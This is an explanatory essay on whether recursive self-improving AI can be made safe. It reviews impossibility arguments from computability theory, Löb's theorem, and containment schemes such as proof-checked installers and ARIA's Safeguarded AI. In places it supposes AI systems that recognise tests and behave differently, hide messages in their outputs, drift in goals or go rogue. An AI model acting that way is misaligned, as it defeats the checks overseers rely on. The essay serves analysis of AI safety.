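# Why knowing that self-improving AI is dangerous may not be enough to make it safe

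## The argument and the terms it uses

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system designs a more capable system, which designs a still more capable one, and so on. Each system in the series is called a generation, and the one it designs is its successor. Some people fear that humans will lose the ability to understand or correct these systems, and that a late generation, far more capable than its overseers, will pursue goals that nobody chose.

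Some pessimists hold that the world could fail to avert the danger of self-improving AI even if every government and AI company understood it, because making such a system safe is so hard. This is their answer to the common reply that a danger this large will get the attention it deserves once enough people see it. "So hard" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them often has no bearing on another.

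### From Good's machine to AI that does AI research

The idea is usually traced to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people needed to make. Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote this passage in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, including its final condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

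That condition matters because Good allowed for the machine itself to supply the method of controlling it, which helps only if the machine is already willing to answer honestly. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he was not arguing against building one. He wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

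Good's argument requires machines that design better machines. It doesn't require a single program that rewrites its own code, though many readers picture one. The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers both. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's work of 2001 for the term, applies it both when an AI system improves its own files and when it builds an entirely new system. A footnote in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that "self" has no philosophical significance here and means only that the process feeds back into itself. The same work describes routes other than better code, including better data and a division of labour among many AI agents.

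*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines self-improvement as recursive when the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making further improvements. People, automated tests and data centres can all be part of the loop. Under this definition, a company doesn't show that it has a self-sustaining loop just by having its AI systems do more of the research each month, because the extra work may go into components that do little for research ability.

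Writers agree less on how much of the work AI must do before a process counts as recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve the term for a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and they say that no such system exists yet. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls something close to this "autonomous recursive self-improvement" and keeps the plain term for loops in which people still take part. So a company could truthfully deny that it has recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense while running a loop that meets the broader definition.

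It is more useful to describe AI's role in AI research by degrees. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, lists over sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates AI's involvement in each from 0 to 5. At level 2 AI assists, speeding up parts of the task while a person drives the work and reviews everything. At level 3 it collaborates, doing large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4 it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported in September 2026 that, on this scale, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August and was fully autonomous in no measured area. Epoch AI concedes that such ratings are quite subjective.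 It also warns that a list based on how people do research would miss progress made in unfamiliar ways.

The danger could arise before level 5. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that people who take less part in the research have fewer opportunities to catch problems and lose the expertise to recognise them. A human can formally remain in the loop while approving work she can no longer follow.

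Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Recursive self-improvement could produce one, or it could peter out if each improvement is much harder to find than the last. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that the field remains divided over whether an explosion is possible and when it might happen, and that many researchers reject the notion outright. The pessimistic argument is stronger if self-improvement is fast, but some parts of it would still hold if it were slow, because rival companies could fail to agree even over ten years.

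### Alignment, and two things called verification

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. A superintelligence is far better than the best people at nearly all of it, and is similar to Good's ultraintelligent machine. An AGI need not be a superintelligence, but if it can do AI research as well as the people who built it, it could help design one. This is why people worry more about the step from AGI to superintelligence than about the step up to AGI.

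Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Makers and humanity may want different things, so a system might faithfully serve a reckless maker. Most of the technical difficulty, however, is in getting a system, and then its successors, to pursue any chosen aim reliably. Automated alignment research means handing part of this work to AI systems, which is roughly what Good's docile machine was supposed to do. Compute is the calculation that goes into training or running an AI system, and researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Pacing means slowing or pausing frontier AI development so that safety work can keep up.

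In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark use "verification" in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first, called system verification below, is finding out whether AI systems and their work are sound, as when they write of people moving their effort towards the "oversight, validation, and verification" of a research laboratory run by AI systems. The second, called agreement verification below, is finding out whether a promise is being kept. They use this sense when they write that developers would need to verify that others have really stopped.

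System verification establishes, by proof or by test, that a given AI system is safe. A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions may be wrong, while a test covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Agreement verification uses inspections, records and measurements of compute to establish that companies or states are keeping a promise about AI development. Either kind of verification can succeed without the other. For example, inspectors could confirm that nobody is training a forbidden system without knowing whether the permitted ones are safe. An agreement such as "no one releases a system until it passes the safety test" would need both a sound test and a way to check that everyone has applied it.

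### An argument for hope

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies risks from advanced AI, laid out the optimistic case without endorsing it. He asked whether the world's elite decision-makers would handle the arrival of human-level AI "just fine" without the special efforts that writers such as Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom were calling for. He credited the three-step structure of the answer to Carl Shulman, adding that Shulman didn't necessarily endorse the details.

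The argument has three steps. The first is that visible signals will precede advanced AI. Conceptual insights often take years of tweaking before they pay off, performance in fields such as vision and speech has mostly risen smoothly, and researchers could track the capacity for self-improvement as it grew. The second is that elites will respond to these signals by taking safety measures. Governments acted on the risk from asteroids, and self-interest gives elites a reason to reduce AI risk that they may not have for cutting carbon emissions, since an AI catastrophe would also harm the people who caused it. The third is that if elites take safety measures, things will go well. Leaders can find the best experts by simple rules of thumb, early AI systems can help to solve the safety problem, and arms races are "not insurmountable".

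Muehlhauser called this a rough argument, not deductively valid as it stood, and gave three reasons why it didn't much comfort him. Elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, he put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals at more than 10 per cent, and he thought any measures elites did take would probably be insufficient. One reader replied with an explanation of how such measures could fail. Reward and punishment, mutually beneficial trade and legal institutions may well control AI systems up to roughly human level and then fail with systems far above it, so decision-makers would draw the wrong lesson from early success.

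The doubt about signals has held up least well. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies trying to automate AI research, are among those who signed Chan and colleagues' warning that humanity could lose control over superhuman systems. Some researchers still reject the whole idea, but the subject is clearly no longer hidden.

The pessimistic argument assumes that there will be warning signs. It disputes the other two links, that people who see the danger will do enough about it and that what they do will work. This is a more ambitious claim than the familiar fear that the danger will take people by surprise. If it is right, better forecasting, public education and franker companies would leave most of the risk in place. It also can't rely on the easiest explanation of disaster, that nobody knew.

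### Three meanings of "insurmountable"

Muehlhauser's optimist wrote that arms races are not insurmountable, while his pessimist might say that the safety problem is insurmountable. "Insurmountable" can mean three different things here, and readers need to know which one is meant before they can judge such a claim.

The strongest claim is that safety is impossible in principle, meaning that no method of making a self-improving AI safe exists, however long people look and however well they cooperate. Only a mathematical or at least very general argument could establish this, and it would have to apply to the systems that people might actually build. A proof that no single procedure can certify every possible program is not enough, because engineers are free to build only programs that they can certify. The record of negotiations between rival powers is irrelevant to this claim, and so is the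 pace of research, except that decades of failure might make a person suspect that the claim is true.

A more modest meaning is that a method exists but people won't find it in time. Judging this claim requires knowing how fast capabilities grow, how quickly safety research advances, and how many failures the world can survive and learn from. Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to leave less time for steering away from the risks, but they also say that AI systems could accelerate safety research, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Favaro and Clark list whether and how the alignment problem would be solved under full recursive self-improvement among the things they are least certain about. In one of their scenarios, the models discover solutions that people have missed, while in another, the occasional misalignment of today's models compounds from one generation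 to the next.

The remaining meaning is that a method exists and somebody finds it in time, but not everyone who could build the system adopts it. The relevant evidence is what governments and companies have done after earlier warnings, what each stands to gain by going ahead while others wait, and whether anyone could detect cheating. The number of parties matters a great deal, because getting a handful to adopt the method is much easier than getting thousands to. Anthropic thinks that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions. More parties could become able to build such systems as the cost falls.

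A writer can slip between these meanings within a few lines, but Favaro and Clark keep them apart when they discuss verifying a worldwide pause. They write that "none of this is necessarily impossible in principle", and cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. They then note that such regimes took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". They reject the first meaning and come close to asserting the second, so the summary "Anthropic says a pause can't be verified" would, on its own, misstate their position.

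The meanings also call for different remedies, but under any of them it is hard to avoid needing all the capable parties to act together. If the problem is a lack of time, a pause would help only if the relevant developers joined it, so a shortage of time becomes partly a problem of adoption. If safety is impossible in principle, the one remaining remedy is never to build the system, which also depends on everyone complying. The main exception is a world in which the safe method is also the cheapest and most effective way to build the system, because selfish developers would then adopt it without being asked.

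### Four links with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows what the pessimist has to establish. Suppose that a good outcome requires four things to happen in sequence, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

The chance that the people who matter recognise the danger is 0.9. If they do, there is a 0.8 chance that they make a serious effort, then a 0.6 chance that the effort finds a working method in time, and then a 0.7 chance that every developer able to build the system uses the method or somebody stops those who don't. The chance that all four links hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.30. The last two links split Muehlhauser's "measures suffice" into a technical part and a political part, because they can fail separately.

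If recognition of the danger were certain, the product would rise only to 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.34, a gain of less than four percentage points. The table compares this with making each of the other links certain instead.

| Link raised to 1, the others unchanged | Chance that all four hold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Danger recognised | 0.34 |
| Serious effort made | 0.38 |
| Method found in time | 0.50 |
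| Method used by all, or others stopped | 0.43 |

Raising the probability of recognition does little because it was already high, and a product of probabilities gains most when its smallest factor is raised. If recognition had started at 0.3, raising it to the same level would have more than tripled the product. The pessimist's case therefore depends on the world being fairly well warned already, or soon to be.

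The product in a calculation like this is the chance of success by one route. We might also avoid catastrophe if progress stalls, which Favaro and Clark consider and think unlikely, or if advanced systems turn out to be aligned without much special effort. So 0.30 in the example doesn't imply a 70 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anyone can also make the product smaller by splitting the story into more steps, especially if they forget that each number should assume success at all the earlier steps. A world that has recognised the danger, made a serious effort and found a working method is probably fairly competent, and the estimate of its chance of getting the method adopted should take that into account.

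Optimists reply that recognition also raises the later numbers, which the table holds fixed. Frightened governments pay for research, frightened researchers change fields, and companies that believe the same bad news have a reason to accept the same limits. If recognition were certain and also raised effort to 0.95, the method to 0.75 and adoption to 0.85 (these numbers are also invented), the product would be about 0.61, twice the starting figure.

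Recognition of the danger comes in degrees, so better recognition could raise the later probabilities even though they already assume that the danger has been recognised. A minister who has read one alarming briefing recognises the danger in some sense. So does a minister who has seen a demonstration, knows that her counterpart abroad has seen it, and has five years to act. Moving from the first condition to the second could change every later probability without changing the 0.9. The optimist therefore needs early, detailed and shared understanding, which is much more than awareness, and the pessimist who says "everyone will know" should specify which of the two he is granting.

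There is some sign of the effect the optimist describes. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This should carry less weight because it is a company's forecast of its own conduct, made before the condition has come close to being met. Still, the forecast makes Anthropic's willingness to stop depend on what others do, and a company that saw no danger would have little reason to make such an offer.

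But knowing what the technology can do may also lower the last number, adoption. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that this prospect could tempt rivals to take or threaten preemptive action. A government that understands the danger will usually also see what it could gain. In the example, if recognition is certain and the two middle numbers stay the same, adoption only has to fall from 0.7 to below 0.63 for the fully informed world to do worse than the one that started with an overall figure of 0.30.

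## What can be proved about a program that rewrites itself

Computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, is the natural place to look for a proof that safety is impossible in principle. It includes impossibility theorems about checking programs, which several writers have applied to superintelligence. The classical theorems are settled, but their application to real machines is open to dispute.

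### Why there is no perfect safety checker

Some programs finish and stop, while others run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell which is which in every case. If somebody had written a perfect halting checker, we could use it to write a second program that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. The second program then loops for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When the second program is given its own text, the checker's answer is wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

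Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) apply Turing's result on the halting problem to safety in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. For any program P and input x, we can write a new program that runs P on x, sealed off from the outside world, and does something harmful if P stops. The new program does harm exactly when P stops on x. A checker that could determine whether every program would do harm could therefore also determine whether every P stops on every x. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no safety checker can be right about every program.

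Rice's theorem, which the logician H. G. Rice published in 1953, generalises the point. If some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) sets out the proof, which uses the same trick. Suppose that a program which never produces any output lacks the property, and let q be a program that has it. (In the opposite case, q is a program that lacks it.) We can build a program that runs P on x and then does whatever q does. This program behaves like q if P stops on x and otherwise never produces any output, so deciding whether it has the property would again solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't apply to properties of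 a program's description, such as whether it has more than 100 states, which is easy to check.

Undecidability results rule out a checker that always finishes, is always right and handles every program. A checker becomes possible if we drop any one of these demands. For example, a checker that can also answer "can't tell" can be right whenever it answers "safe" or "unsafe". If we run only the programs it calls safe, we lose some harmless programs but admit no harmful ones. A careful engineer would want something close to this anyway, since rejecting a safe program usually does much less harm than approving a dangerous one.

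In principle, we can decide whether a program halts on a sealed machine with finite memory. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must be repeating itself and will never halt. But waiting that long is impractical, since even 300 bits allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita compares this to chess, which is finite but which nobody can solve by working through every position.

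### From the theorem to a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues, in a paper whose final version appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, go on to conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. To reach their conclusion, they add the assumption that a superintelligence can simulate any program, that its input is the state of the world and may be arbitrarily complex, and that at least one operation available to it harms people.

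This definition is strict. A strategy that stops every harmful action but also many harmless ones would fail it, even though most people would be glad to have such a strategy.

The assumption also confuses the ability to simulate any program with the ability to act on the results. A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, and that code can carry out any computation, but the language gives it no instruction for deleting the user's files. Bugs aside, we know the code won't delete those files even if we haven't predicted what it will do. The theorem applies only if arbitrary simulated programs can perform the harmful operation, which a sandbox is designed to prevent.

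The better argument for pessimism is that harm doesn't correspond to any particular instruction in a program. A machine that can only print text might still persuade somebody to do something terrible, and no list of forbidden operations will include persuasion. The obstacle in that case is that we can't define harm or predict people well enough. It may be a very serious obstacle, but it is separate from undecidability and would remain even if the halting problem had an easy solution.

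### When the program changes

So far the program has stayed the same while we examined it, but Gumbau Mezquita considers one that changes. He represents self-modification as any computable rule that takes a program and returns its successor. He asks for which programs the rule preserves safety status, meaning that the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and meets two technical conditions, no algorithm can answer this for all programs. The proof uses Rice's theorem again, because having a successor with the same safety status is a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

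He draws a stronger conclusion from this, that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when we know the present one is. That doesn't follow, because his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer on every input, and the rule removes a program's answers on every input but one. If the present version is safe, its successor isn't, so an algorithm that always predicts failure is always right. The stronger conclusion does hold for some other rules, such as one under which the successor is safe only if the present version would finish some calculation that has no bearing on its own safety.

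So the rule the engineers allow matters a great deal. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if a system can rewrite itself only by a small, fixed set of changes, though he adds that such a system gives up some of its capacity for self-improvement. He also writes that the results do not imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

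A system that has to approve its own successor faces a different obstacle, even if it designed the successor and understands it completely.

It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a formal system, a set of axioms and rules of proof, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □S for the statement "T proves S". Ideally, T could prove that its own proofs are reliable, which means proving □S → S (if T proves S, then S is true) for every statement S. By Löb's theorem, T can prove □S → S only if it can already prove S.

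The argument uses three standard facts. If T proves a sentence A, then T can prove that A is provable. T can also prove that if A and A → B are both provable, so is B, and that whatever is provable is provably provable (□A → □□A). Now suppose that T proves □S → S. Self-reference of the kind Gödel introduced gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "if T proves L, then S", or □L → S.

1. Since L implies □L → S, T proves that □L implies □(□L → S).
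2. Chaining proofs, T proves that □L implies □□L → □S.
3. Since □L gives □□L, T proves that □L implies □S.
4. By the supposition, □S gives S, so T proves □L → S.
5. But that is what L amounts to, so T proves L.
6. Then T proves □L as well, and together with step 4 this gives S.

If S is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, trusting the proofs of S means asserting that T is consistent. The theorem then implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

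Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied this to self-improving AI in their 2013 work on "tiling agents", which can approve successors of their own kind over and over, like a tile repeating across a floor. For example, suppose an agent A reasons in T and takes an action only when T proves the action safe. A is considering building B, a faster agent that follows the same rule in T.

A can't list everything B will do, but it can prove that B will take an action only if T proves that action safe. To approve B, A must then get from "T proves that this action is safe" to "this action is safe" for whatever action B chooses. By Löb's theorem, T supplies this step, □S → S, only for actions that T already proves safe. A would therefore have to find a proof for each of B's possible actions in advance, which is the work it wanted to hand over. A would have the same difficulty with an exact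 copy of itself, so the problem doesn't depend on B being cleverer than A or having different goals.

The obvious way around this works for only a limited number of generations. A reasons in a stronger system, consisting of T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, so it can approve a B that reasons in T. But B can approve only a successor that reasons in something weaker than T, and so on. If the makers start with ten layers of this kind of axiom, they get about ten generations, each able to prove less than the one before.

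The obstacle from Löb's theorem affects an agent that acts only on proof and requires its successor to supply proofs in the same system. Nobody builds frontier AI this way. Companies test a new model and release it if the results look good enough, and mathematicians rely on their axioms without a proof that the axioms are consistent. The theorem rules out one especially attractive kind of guarantee, in which each generation certifies the next by its own standards indefinitely. The first generation therefore can't get certainty about the tenth in this way, but that doesn't mean the tenth will be dangerous.

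### Gödel machines and logical induction

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, from 2003, is the best-known proposal for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is an improvement. Part of the program searches for proofs. The program rewrites its code only when it finds a proof that doing so would yield more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. The rewrite may change the proof searcher itself.

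A Gödel machine can prove that a rewrite is an improvement only in a narrow sense. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. If the axioms about the environment are wrong, it can prove that a disastrous rewrite is an improvement. If the utility function leaves out something people care about, every proved improvement may make matters worse for them. The machine may also never rewrite itself, because useful rewrites may have no proof that it can find. Löb's theorem makes this more likely for the rewrites that matter most, those that replace the proof searcher with a better one whose later decisions the machine must rely on. So a Gödel machine needs to be given a correct model of the world and a correct statement of what its makers want, and producing these is a large part of the safety problem.

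Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, loosens the demand for proof by using an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Its defining condition is that, if these probabilities are treated as prices for bets, no trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. This implies, among other things, that the algorithm comes to assign high probability to the consistency of its own axioms and to treat its future probabilities as accurate. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because assigning a statement a probability of 99.9 per cent is not the same as proving it.

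This solves part of the problem, because a reasoner can trust a later version of itself without contradiction. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also concern only beliefs, so an AI system could be justifiably confident that its successor will be excellent at arithmetic and still be wrong about what the successor will do with it.

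### Three larger claims of impossibility

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the best-known case that advanced AI is uncontrollable. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he complains that researchers assume the control problem can be solved, although nobody has shown that it can, even in principle. He concludes that we can at most make AI safer, never completely safe, and that this isn't enough because "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake.

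The practical conclusion in that sentence is hard to accept. A one-in-two chance of catastrophe and a one-in-a-million chance both fall short of complete safety, but any sane person would give up a great deal to get from the first to the second. People already live with small risks of extinction, such as from asteroids. Someone can think that only a tiny risk would be acceptable without thinking that it has to be zero.

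Yampolskiy concentrates on recursively self-improving superintelligence because it is the hardest case, so a solution to it would also apply to easier ones. That is a good reason to start there if one hopes to find a solution, but showing that the hardest case has no solution would leave the easier ones open. He leaves them to future work, apart from remarking that a program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully verifiable.

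To his credit, he quotes at length an objection from Yudkowsky, a pessimist about AI. Yudkowsky's objection is that calling safe AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the problem is solvable but that nobody will get around to solving it in time. That is the second of the three meanings of "insurmountable", and it doesn't require a proof that safe AI is impossible.

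*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five impossibility results. The most solid is that checking whether a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that one bad example is enough to prove an unsafe system unsafe, but no known method can always confirm in a feasible time that a safe system is safe. Unlike the halting problem, this problem can be solved in principle, and the result is about the worst case. Yao explicitly assumes worst-case checking, and also that society's tolerance for error shrinks towards zero as AI grows more capable.

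He defends focusing on the worst case by arguing that a capable system with bad aims will search for the rare situations in which its safeguards fail, so good average performance offers little reassurance. This seems right about a system that already has bad aims, but the argument is much weaker when the question is whether a given training method produces such a system.

The other four arguments are weaker. In one, Yao argues that the set of safe neural networks has zero volume among all networks of a given kind, so training will never hit it. But on a bounded range of inputs, a network that is safe with some margin stays safe when its weights change slightly, so such networks fill a region with positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies had a hazard below 1 per cent. Such policies are rare, but training is designed to find rare policies.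 In another argument, Yao concludes that safe behaviours are vanishingly scarce by assuming that exactly one behaviour is safe. Yao also writes of a "fundamental logical contradiction" in the abstract, but describes the results in the discussion as "not a declaration of impossibility".

Großmann (2026) claims less than the title *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* suggests. He grants that narrow, well-specified aims may be achievable under restricted conditions and that the computational results he cites are worst-case ones. But he denies that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended deployment, where situations arise that nobody listed beforehand. He connects the theorems to practice by arguing that safety requires such a guarantee. One could object that bridges, medicines and governments don't come with one either. He would answer that AI differs in scale, since a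 tiny failure rate still produces many failures over millions of uses and a system that copies itself can multiply a single failure.

### Proving things about one program at a time

The most direct reply to all these arguments is that engineers can choose to build only what they can certify, and some have done so. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. They wrote it in C, a general-purpose language, but Rice's theorem did not prevent the proof because they had designed the kernel to make one possible.

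Undecidability guarantees that a problem will always have hard cases, but it's a poor guide to whether a particular case is one of them. Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to convey how hard containment would be, but it also illustrates this point. The problem is to find which very simple machines do the most work before they stop, and no algorithm solves it in general. When they wrote, nobody had settled the case of machines with five working states, and about 40 such machines had resisted every attempt to prove that they run for ever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them, with a proof that a computer could check. The six-state case remains open.

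The same idea applies to self-modification. Suppose that a small installer, which the AI system can't alter, controls which version runs. It installs a new version only if the version comes with a proof that it obeys some rule, for example that it never sends data outside a certain network. If the first version obeys the rule and the installer works correctly, every later version will obey the rule too. The installer only has to check a proof that somebody else found, which is a mechanical task, rather than decide whether an arbitrary program obeys the rule. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the people who trust the formal system do so from outside it, so the system doesn't have to prove its own soundness.

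A proof checker can be far simpler than the AI system it supervises. This weakens Gumbau Mezquita's argument against using one AI system to supervise another, which is that a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be a general system, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. He discusses supervision by proof checker, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code, and notes that it prevents the system from taking a safe action when the proof is too long or too hard to find.

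Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works for things like train scheduling, but that we want superintelligence for epidemics, poverty and climate change, and a machine that can help with those can't work within the limits of formal verification. They may be right, but this is a forecast about engineering and doesn't follow from their theorem. The way present AI is built is stronger evidence for their view. People wrote seL4 line by line with a proof in mind, but nobody writes a large neural network that way. Großmann also notes that verifying even simple properties of some common kinds of network is NP-complete, which in practice means that the work can grow explosively with the network's size.

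Others would accept a high probability of safety instead of proof. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, provided that the tests resemble the situations it will meet. Three thousand tests without a failure would therefore support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand. Yao thinks society will demand a rate of one in a billion, which would take about three billion tests to support. He also calculates that a system which met this standard while making a thousand decisions a second would still fail every 11.6 days on average, and he calls each of these failures catastrophic. Most errors are not catastrophic, so this greatly overstates the danger, but the calculation does show that a small probability of failure per decision can add up to a large one over a year.

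The proviso about resemblance is the real weakness. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems, each of which passes every test so far and fails on the next input nobody has tried. He grants that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident. A system that could recognise a test might produce something similar on purpose, and a system that rewrites itself may no longer be the one that passed. (Whether goals do drift from one generation to the next is a matter for experiment, not computability theory.)

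The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has remarked that failure so far is weak evidence of impossibility. This seems correct, because few people have worked on the problem, and not for very long, and a hard problem looks just like an impossible one until somebody solves it. But the remark is no reason to expect a solution soon, and it does not address the second meaning of "insurmountable".

### The gap between the proof and the world

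Even if we do get a proof, it will rest on a mathematical model of the world and a written specification, and if either is wrong, the system can be dangerous even though the proof contains no errors. The seL4 proof, for example, assumes that the processor behaves as its model describes. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets through timing effects that the model left out. These effects arise when a processor does work in advance, based on a prediction of what it will need next.

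The gap is wider with AI. Großmann imagines a system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. Then a new pathogen turns up that relies on a closely related interaction, and the same knowledge becomes dangerous. A safety proof from before the discovery would still be valid, but its assumptions would not match the real world.

Guaranteed safe AI is the most serious attempt to work within this limit. David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others set it out in 2024. Großmann summarises the approach as combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative guarantee. He objects that the guarantee is conditional on the world model and the specification, and that a sufficiently accurate model of an open and changing world is a lot to assume.

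In *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple answers that the model has to support proofs of limits, for instance that the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1 per cent, but needn't predict everything. He said that successful scientific theories tend to be simple, even where the best engineering designs are too complicated for anyone to follow. A superintelligence could therefore produce an incomprehensible design with an incomprehensible proof, and a computer could check the proof against assumptions that the scientific community is just about able to audit. He thinks that audit would take many thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

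He led a British programme along these lines, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder. He compared a powerful AI system to uranium, a dangerous material that does useful work inside a containment vessel. People give the confined system a precisely specified problem and let out only the solution, with a proof that it meets the specification. The programme doesn't try to prove that the system itself is safe.

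Even then, a hostile system might hide something in the solution, such as a message engraved in the design of a face mask. Dalrymple proposes adding perhaps fifty tie-breaking criteria, such as the smoothest shape or the most uniform curvature, until the problem has exactly one best answer. The system can then give that answer or refuse, and neither gives it any influence. This avoids having to know the system's goals, but it confines the system to problems that people can specify completely, which Dalrymple estimates account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. That is a lot of money, but people would still be tempted to use AI some other way in the remaining 88 per cent or more of the economy.

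ARIA has since announced, in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that it would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use the programme's tools, because frontier AI had advanced so quickly, and would broaden the tools instead. The updated thesis in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives priority to this tooling and to cybersecurity. Dalrymple, the programme's founder, has left, and Nora Ammann now leads it. He expects usable tools by the end of 2027, which roughly matches his 2022 prediction that the work would take five to ten years. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that the tools would have to be ready now to keep a dangerous superintelligence from being deployed.

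He also gave up the plan's political premise, that everyone with enough compute to be dangerous would agree to use this method or an equivalent one for AI. He argues that China's effort to make its own advanced chips has removed the incentive for a general slowdown. He now expects some AI systems to go rogue and wants the proof tools to help well-behaved systems cooperate against them.

On the technical question, he still thinks that, given time and cooperation, the containment would hold for decades and the proofs would work. But he no longer believes the time and cooperation will be available, so he agrees with the pessimists on the second and third meanings of "insurmountable" and disagrees with them on the first.

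Yet his estimate of the probability of doom has fallen from above 70 per cent in 2022 to under 5 per cent, mainly because long conversations with recent models led him to think that they were growing wise as well as clever. He describes this evidence as "so empirical, as opposed to rigorous, that I can't even transfer the evidence". Anyone who hasn't had those conversations has little reason to adopt his estimate. If he is wrong about the models' character, the proofs would have been the fallback, and they are late by his own timetable.

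## How many attempts there would be, and how much time

Where nobody can prove that a technology is safe, engineers usually learn from its failures. After boilers burst and aircraft crashed, they knew what to change in the next ones. This works only if somebody survives the failure and has time to make the change before a more dangerous version arrives. The claim that people won't find a safe way to build self-improving AI in time rests on doubts about both conditions.

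### The first attempt at which failure is fatal

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since reissued it. As in the objection Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky doesn't claim that alignment is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future containing the simple ideas that turn out to work. He compares these missing ideas to the ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The ReLU made large neural networks much easier to train, yet for decades most researchers used a more complicated function that worked worse.

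He would also settle for a system that carried out one enormous feat of engineering with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks anyone who could build such a system could probably get the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

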